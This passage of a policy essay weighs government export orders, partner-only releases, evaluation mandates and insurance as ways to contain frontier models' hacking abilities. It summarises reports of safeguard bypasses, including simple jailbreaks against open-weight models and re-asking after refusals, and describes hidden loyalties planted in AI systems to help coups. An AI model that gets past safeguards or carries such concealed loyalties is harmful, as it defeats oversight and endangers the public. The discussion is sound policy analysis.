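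Most outside experts who commented took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She also thought Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model less useful to defenders. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* discloses that Anthropic had asked her for the review, so her opinion is not fully independent. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found it odd that the abilities in the paper were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

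But the comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a determined attacker might have got more with the same method. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Unless officials publish that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether they knew of something more serious.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known method and doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against new ones.

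Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's verdict is public only in Anthropic's words. If Anthropic reports it fairly, the verdict weakens the case for the order, because it covers the safeguards Fable 5 had on the day the government forced the model offline.

### Security concern or punishment

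Officials said they acted because Anthropic hadn't taken them seriously. They had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of the voluntary review scheme in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before the shutdown. According to Sacks, they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

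Those accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be willing to repair a product and still refuse to take it off the market in the meantime. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

An official also told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Scoop*). Such a delay would be a short adaptation buffer. Some officials reportedly also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

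Critics suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government put no similar controls on the other models that could do what Amazon had reported. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful in August.

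The ruling concerned another department and another set of measures, so it can't show why the Commerce Department acted. The best evidence against a purely political motive is that the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, less than two weeks after the order. But hostility to Anthropic might explain why it received an order backed by penalties when OpenAI received a request before its launch, though OpenAI's early cooperation might also explain this. Most likely, officials had a real security worry and handled it more harshly because they already distrusted Anthropic.

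### Release to selected partners

A developer can also give defenders a head start by releasing a model to a few trusted organisations and withholding it from everyone else.

Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's summary, *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

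Cloudflare, a partner that protects and speeds up websites, reported finding about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Another partner, Mozilla, patched 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The two scans covered different versions of Firefox, so they are not a clean comparison of the models.

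In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out that almost none of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's report had been fixed, complained that the company withheld the details, and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic itself says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. A head start therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they patch flaws before attackers get a similar model.

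When the Commerce Department eased its order on 26 June, it took over deciding which partners could use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign members of Project Glasswing did not regain access then, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it after the department had withdrawn the controls.

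OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't judge whether they were the organisations with the most to defend. It already had its own system for vetting cyber defenders, which it had used for an earlier model in April. OpenAI accepted the government's process as a short-term step but said the process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

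The number of partners involves a trade-off. More partners can repair more systems, but each one is another place where an outsider could get in. If each partner has a chance *q* of letting an intruder use the model during a year, and the partners are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* partners does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.5%, the chance is about 10% with 20 partners, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. A leak of this kind is much less harmful than stolen weights, because the developer can end the partner's access once it notices.

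Partner release also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait. A developer might favour its biggest customers, and a government might favour its friends. Published criteria for joining would reduce both risks, but neither Anthropic's government list nor OpenAI's had any.

### A standard for bypasses

Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. The objection is fair because AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. A workable rule has to distinguish serious bypasses from trivial ones.

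With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale for this at the end of June. It has four criteria.

| Criterion | When a bypass scores high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up even experts, beyond what other available tools can do |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
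| Discoverability | The method is already widely known |

Amazon's finding would score very low for capability gain if Anthropic's account is right, and high if Sacks's is. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but both sides could use it to work out what to test. It doesn't yet include a threshold score that would justify a government order. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, so an independent body such as CAISI should do the scoring in serious cases.

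Measuring capability gain against other available tools also misses small gains that add up across releases. If five developers in turn each release a model slightly better at hacking than the last, no single release adds much, but together they spread a dangerous ability. Hoefer contrasts this incremental approach with restricting any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. The stricter approach is easier to administer but would cover nearly every frontier model.

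Before a model is released, officials should ask what it can do, because they may still be able to keep the ability from spreading. Once similar models are on sale, recalling one of them stops very few attackers and greatly disrupts its lawful users, so officials should have to show that it offers something the others don't.

The June settlement contains no such test. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, but its criticism is accurate. Other developers could not learn from the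 letter how strong their own safeguards have to be.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable. The rules' licence requirement for model weights would not have stopped foreigners from using the models online.

### Lost users and foreign alternatives

The shutdown hurt cyber defenders immediately. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the strongest tools from defenders would give adversaries a chance to catch up.

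Customers who lose an American model can also move to a downloadable Chinese one, which no government can switch off. There are no public figures on how many did so in June. Eighteen days is probably too short for most companies to rebuild a product around another model, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But a capable security team can change models quickly, as Hugging Face did when it switched to GLM-5.2 during the July breach, though no export order prompted that change.

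The order may also weaken trust in access to American models over the longer term. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. Spencer Fane advises companies to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to require suppliers to show that they can change models. Companies that follow this advice will be less exposed to the next order, which will make that order less effective, particularly if they switch to open-weight models.

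No second order against a model has become public. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November, but it covers chips in data centres, not the use of models. Developers still have to take the government's power to issue such orders into account, even when it isn't used. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the testing.

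## Which routes to a capable model each instrument closes

The June order cut off every customer of two American models within hours, but it had no effect on models that anyone could already download. Evaluation mandates and insurance obligations also have gaps, and which gap matters depends on who wants the model. The five cases below assume that the United States keeps its current chip controls and adds two measures that do not exist in this form today, an evaluation mandate that can hold back a release and compulsory catastrophe insurance.

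### A criminal group using ordinary accounts

Suppose a ransomware gang opens several accounts with an American developer and asks its best public model for a way into a hospital's network. The evaluation mandate keeps the model off the market until its safeguards pass tests. After release, the developer can look for suspicious requests and close the gang's accounts. Insurance gives the developer a financial reason to keep looking, provided the law makes it liable for what customers do. Chip controls don't affect this route, because the model runs on the developer's chips.

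The gang can switch to an open-weight model, where nobody can close its account. Refusals are unlikely to stop it either. In the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Switching also saves money. A long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although neither open model got as far as Opus.

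Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also got past the safeguards of earlier open models with little trouble. A gang that uses an open model therefore has to accept one that is a few months behind the most advanced models, but nobody can take it away.

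### A large Chinese developer

Chip export controls restrict a foreign developer's ability to build a capable model more than the other two instruments do. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon supplied 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. An American evaluation mandate or insurance obligation would apply only if the developer sold its model in the United States, and the developer could avoid both by giving up that market.

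Export controls leave several routes open, including smuggling, renting small clusters, using Huawei's chips and distillation. The American Action Forum compares the controls to those that Western countries coordinated through a committee during the Cold War. Those controls delayed their adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it.

A shortage of chips may not delay every ability equally, because a developer can concentrate its chips on the abilities it values most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

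Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Anthropic's results suggest that the delay achieved little.

### An American company about to publish weights

An evaluation mandate matters most for open-weight models, because a company can't undo the release of a model's weights. Testers have to judge the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. If the law requires approval before release, officials can refuse it. California's law doesn't require approval.

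An insurer could also block publication by declining to cover the years of liability that follow. Chip controls don't bind an American company at home. An export order on the weights might work if it arrived before the upload. However, the government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recounts. An AI company could bring a similar court challenge.

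Blocking publication of a model's weights limits the spread of capable AI only if the model is more capable than those already available to download. Otherwise, it mainly deprives users of the benefits of open weights, which include private hosting, a model that its developer can't alter or retire, and some kinds of safety research. Once the weights are public, none of the three instruments can recall them.

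### A state that steals the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights won't submit them for evaluation or buy insurance, so neither requirement directly stops theft. An evaluation mandate could make theft slightly easier if it gives outside testers copies of the weights, so testers should work on the developer's own systems. Insurance helps if the developer has to pay for harm done with stolen weights, because the insurer then has a reason to inspect the developer's security.

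Chip controls start to matter once a state has stolen a model, because they limit how many copies it can run. China has enough chips to run a great many. A poorer state might be able to run only enough copies for one team of hackers, but that team could still do serious damage.

Only better security closes this route, and lawmakers would have to write a minimum standard for it into a mandate or an insurance condition.

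### A small developer in a third country, two years later

On the central estimates used earlier, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations and $1 billion to train today would take about 10²⁴ operations and $4.4 million in December 2028. The cost would be $111 million if costs fell only threefold a year, and less than $200,000 if they fell 75-fold a year.

Trained with 10²⁴ operations, the new model would fall below the compute thresholds in both European and American law, so the developer could probably sell it in either place without an evaluation. The 757 H100s that a data centre is now allowed to rent to Chinese companies could train it in under six weeks, and a hundred could do it in ten months. To prevent this, export officials would have to track a few racks of old chips. Compulsory insurance would apply only in countries where the developer had customers.

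The developer would probably not need to train a model from scratch anyway. If open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, it could download an equally capable one long before it could train its own. By then the main protections would be the third country's own laws and any defences others had built.

| Case | Evaluation mandate | Compulsory insurance | Export controls | What stays open |
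|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with ordinary accounts | Delays release, improves safeguards | Rewards monitoring of customers | Chip controls do nothing | Open-weight models |
| Large Chinese developer | Applies only to US sales | Applies only to US sales | Fewer and dearer chips | Smuggling, Chinese chips, distillation |
| US company publishing weights | Can stop it before the upload | Insurer can refuse cover | Legally doubtful | Foreign open-weight models |
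| State that steals weights | Little, unless it sets security standards | Insurer inspects security | Fewer copies running | Theft |
| Small foreign developer in 2028 | Model is below the threshold | Applies only where it sells | Too few chips to track | Nearly everything |

### How the instruments depend on one another

A hold on release works only until a developer outside the law publishes an equally capable model. If officials hold a model back for *h* months, and the best developer outside the law is *L* months behind and publishes its weights, the public goes without the capability for

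min(*h*, *L*)

months. When *L* is five, a twelve-month hold buys five months. Tighter chip controls might add about two months to *L*, on the estimate given earlier, and so make a long hold more useful. Without an evaluation mandate, on the other hand, chip controls could hold back Chinese developers while an American company published something better.

Chip controls also reduce the number of developers that need to be evaluated. A government can inspect five companies at home far more easily than it can negotiate common tests with twenty countries. But a country that can't buy American chips has less reason to agree to American tests, so the controls may make it harder to evaluate the few foreign developers that remain.

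Insurers need test results to set fair prices. Suppose two developers each buy $2 billion of cover. One has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and the other a 1-in-4,000 chance, so the insurer's expected annual losses are $2 million and $500,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart would charge both the average, $1.25 million, plus its margin. The safer developer would then pay $750,000 too much and get no discount for its care. Liability alone can also discourage testing, because a bad result helps anyone who later sues. Under a mandate, developers can't skip the tests to avoid that risk.

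Strict rules at home can push users towards foreign models, especially cheap ones. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to leading American models on long tasks and about half as expensive to run. Developers would find it harder to move abroad than users would to switch models, because developers need enormous numbers of chips, which the United States can withhold from many countries. A mandate that applies to sales would also bind them wherever they were based. A rule on training or internal use, like the one in the SAFE AI draft, gives developers more reason to move, because work done abroad might escape it.

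### Restriction or defence

Some critics think governments should spend less effort on restricting capable models and more on withstanding them. Toner would use the adaptation buffer to build defences, but still accepts short delays. In Toner's experience, many people who call for nonproliferation want only a year or two of delay, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that if restrictions delay the spread of capable AI by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for what follows. It adds that a defence relying on one bottleneck can fail when somebody finds a cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan would fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, offer more rewards to people who report flaws, and screen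 orders for synthetic DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the software that security researchers have used for years to find bugs automatically. It long ago surpassed people at this and was free to download, yet it mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down some of the biggest sites on the internet. They object to licensing and to bans on open weights, but not to all restrictions. They consider chip controls a modest measure and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

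Project Glasswing offers the best evidence on whether defenders use such time. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues say a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months later. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates GLM-5.3 as equal to closed models from six or seven months earlier, which would make it slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Based on results from three simulated networks, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model at that level. The head start therefore lasted between five and seven months.

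During that time, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unchecked ones | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

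Only 1,862 of the reports had been through the outside firms, so thousands of confirmed flaws had not reached the people who could fix them. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic attributes much of the backlog to a lack of staff.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted nearly 12,000 new findings but just 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. The 15 fixes are from Anthropic's public ledger, which gives details of only some findings. The dashboard's total of fixes had risen by 208 from the early September figure of 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that outsiders cannot count what partners such as Microsoft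 and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Even at 208 patches in eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 flaws already reported to them. But the backlog is less serious than its size suggests. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, although early patches may partly explain the low number.

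Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks last spring. Open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft tried to spare maintainers the sorting by reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

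At the recent pace, two more months of restricted access would yield about 225 extra open-source patches, or 5% of the backlog. Paying more people to write patches would help far more than a longer hold, which supports the critics on spending. The hold still has some use, because those people need time to work. Bernardi and colleagues likewise treat adaptation as a complement to restricting capabilities.

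The strongest reply to the critics is that some attacks are much easier than the defence. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each fix repaired and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox. Publishing a patch can help attackers before it protects anyone, and finding flaws faster gives them more such opportunities.

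Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Mozilla could narrow this opening by shipping fixes sooner, and that an attacker still has to lure people to a malicious website. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a wave of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, Lambert largely stands by that view but is nervous about it. The wave is hard to interpret because defenders disclose flaws too.

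The case for holding models back is stronger for biology than for hacking, yet Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but vaccines take months to make and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points. That should stop many amateurs, but it is less likely to stop a trained biologist with a laboratory.

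Such defences also do little about a developer losing control of its own model. Toner says that the argument for adaptation concerns misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

### Concentrated power

A different objection is that restrictions leave the most capable systems with a few companies and the officials who approve access to them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could help a small group seize power. Until now, coups have needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check.

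AI could help one person or a small group seize power in at least three ways. A head of government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone who builds such systems could hide a loyalty in them before an army or ministry installs them. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

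If a developer can keep using a model while its release is on hold, the hold makes it more likely that only the developer will have use of it. Official lists of approved customers, like those for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, add the risk of favouritism. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that licensing would grow into lasting control over which AI research and products the public may see. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an early example.

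Defenders of restriction can reply that power was already concentrated, because so few companies can afford frontier training. Publishing every finished model wouldn't change that. The leading developer would still have a better one in training, and a citizen running a downloaded model on a gaming chip could hardly compete with a company that has a million chips. This is a good answer to people who see open weights as the remedy, but it does little to justify secret customer lists, which give officials a power they would not otherwise have.

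Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that don't require publishing weights. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the developers' own executives and the government. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, and companies would disclose what their internal models can do. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems. A legislature or court with its own access to such a model could check the executive branch's claims about it.

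Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. One possible limit is to review any restriction as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appears. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Under a review requirement, officials would have had to reconsider any cyber restrictions on Mythos 5 in November 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ending the restrictions automatically would go too far, because two models that do equally well on three simulated networks may differ greatly in what they can do with a pathogen.
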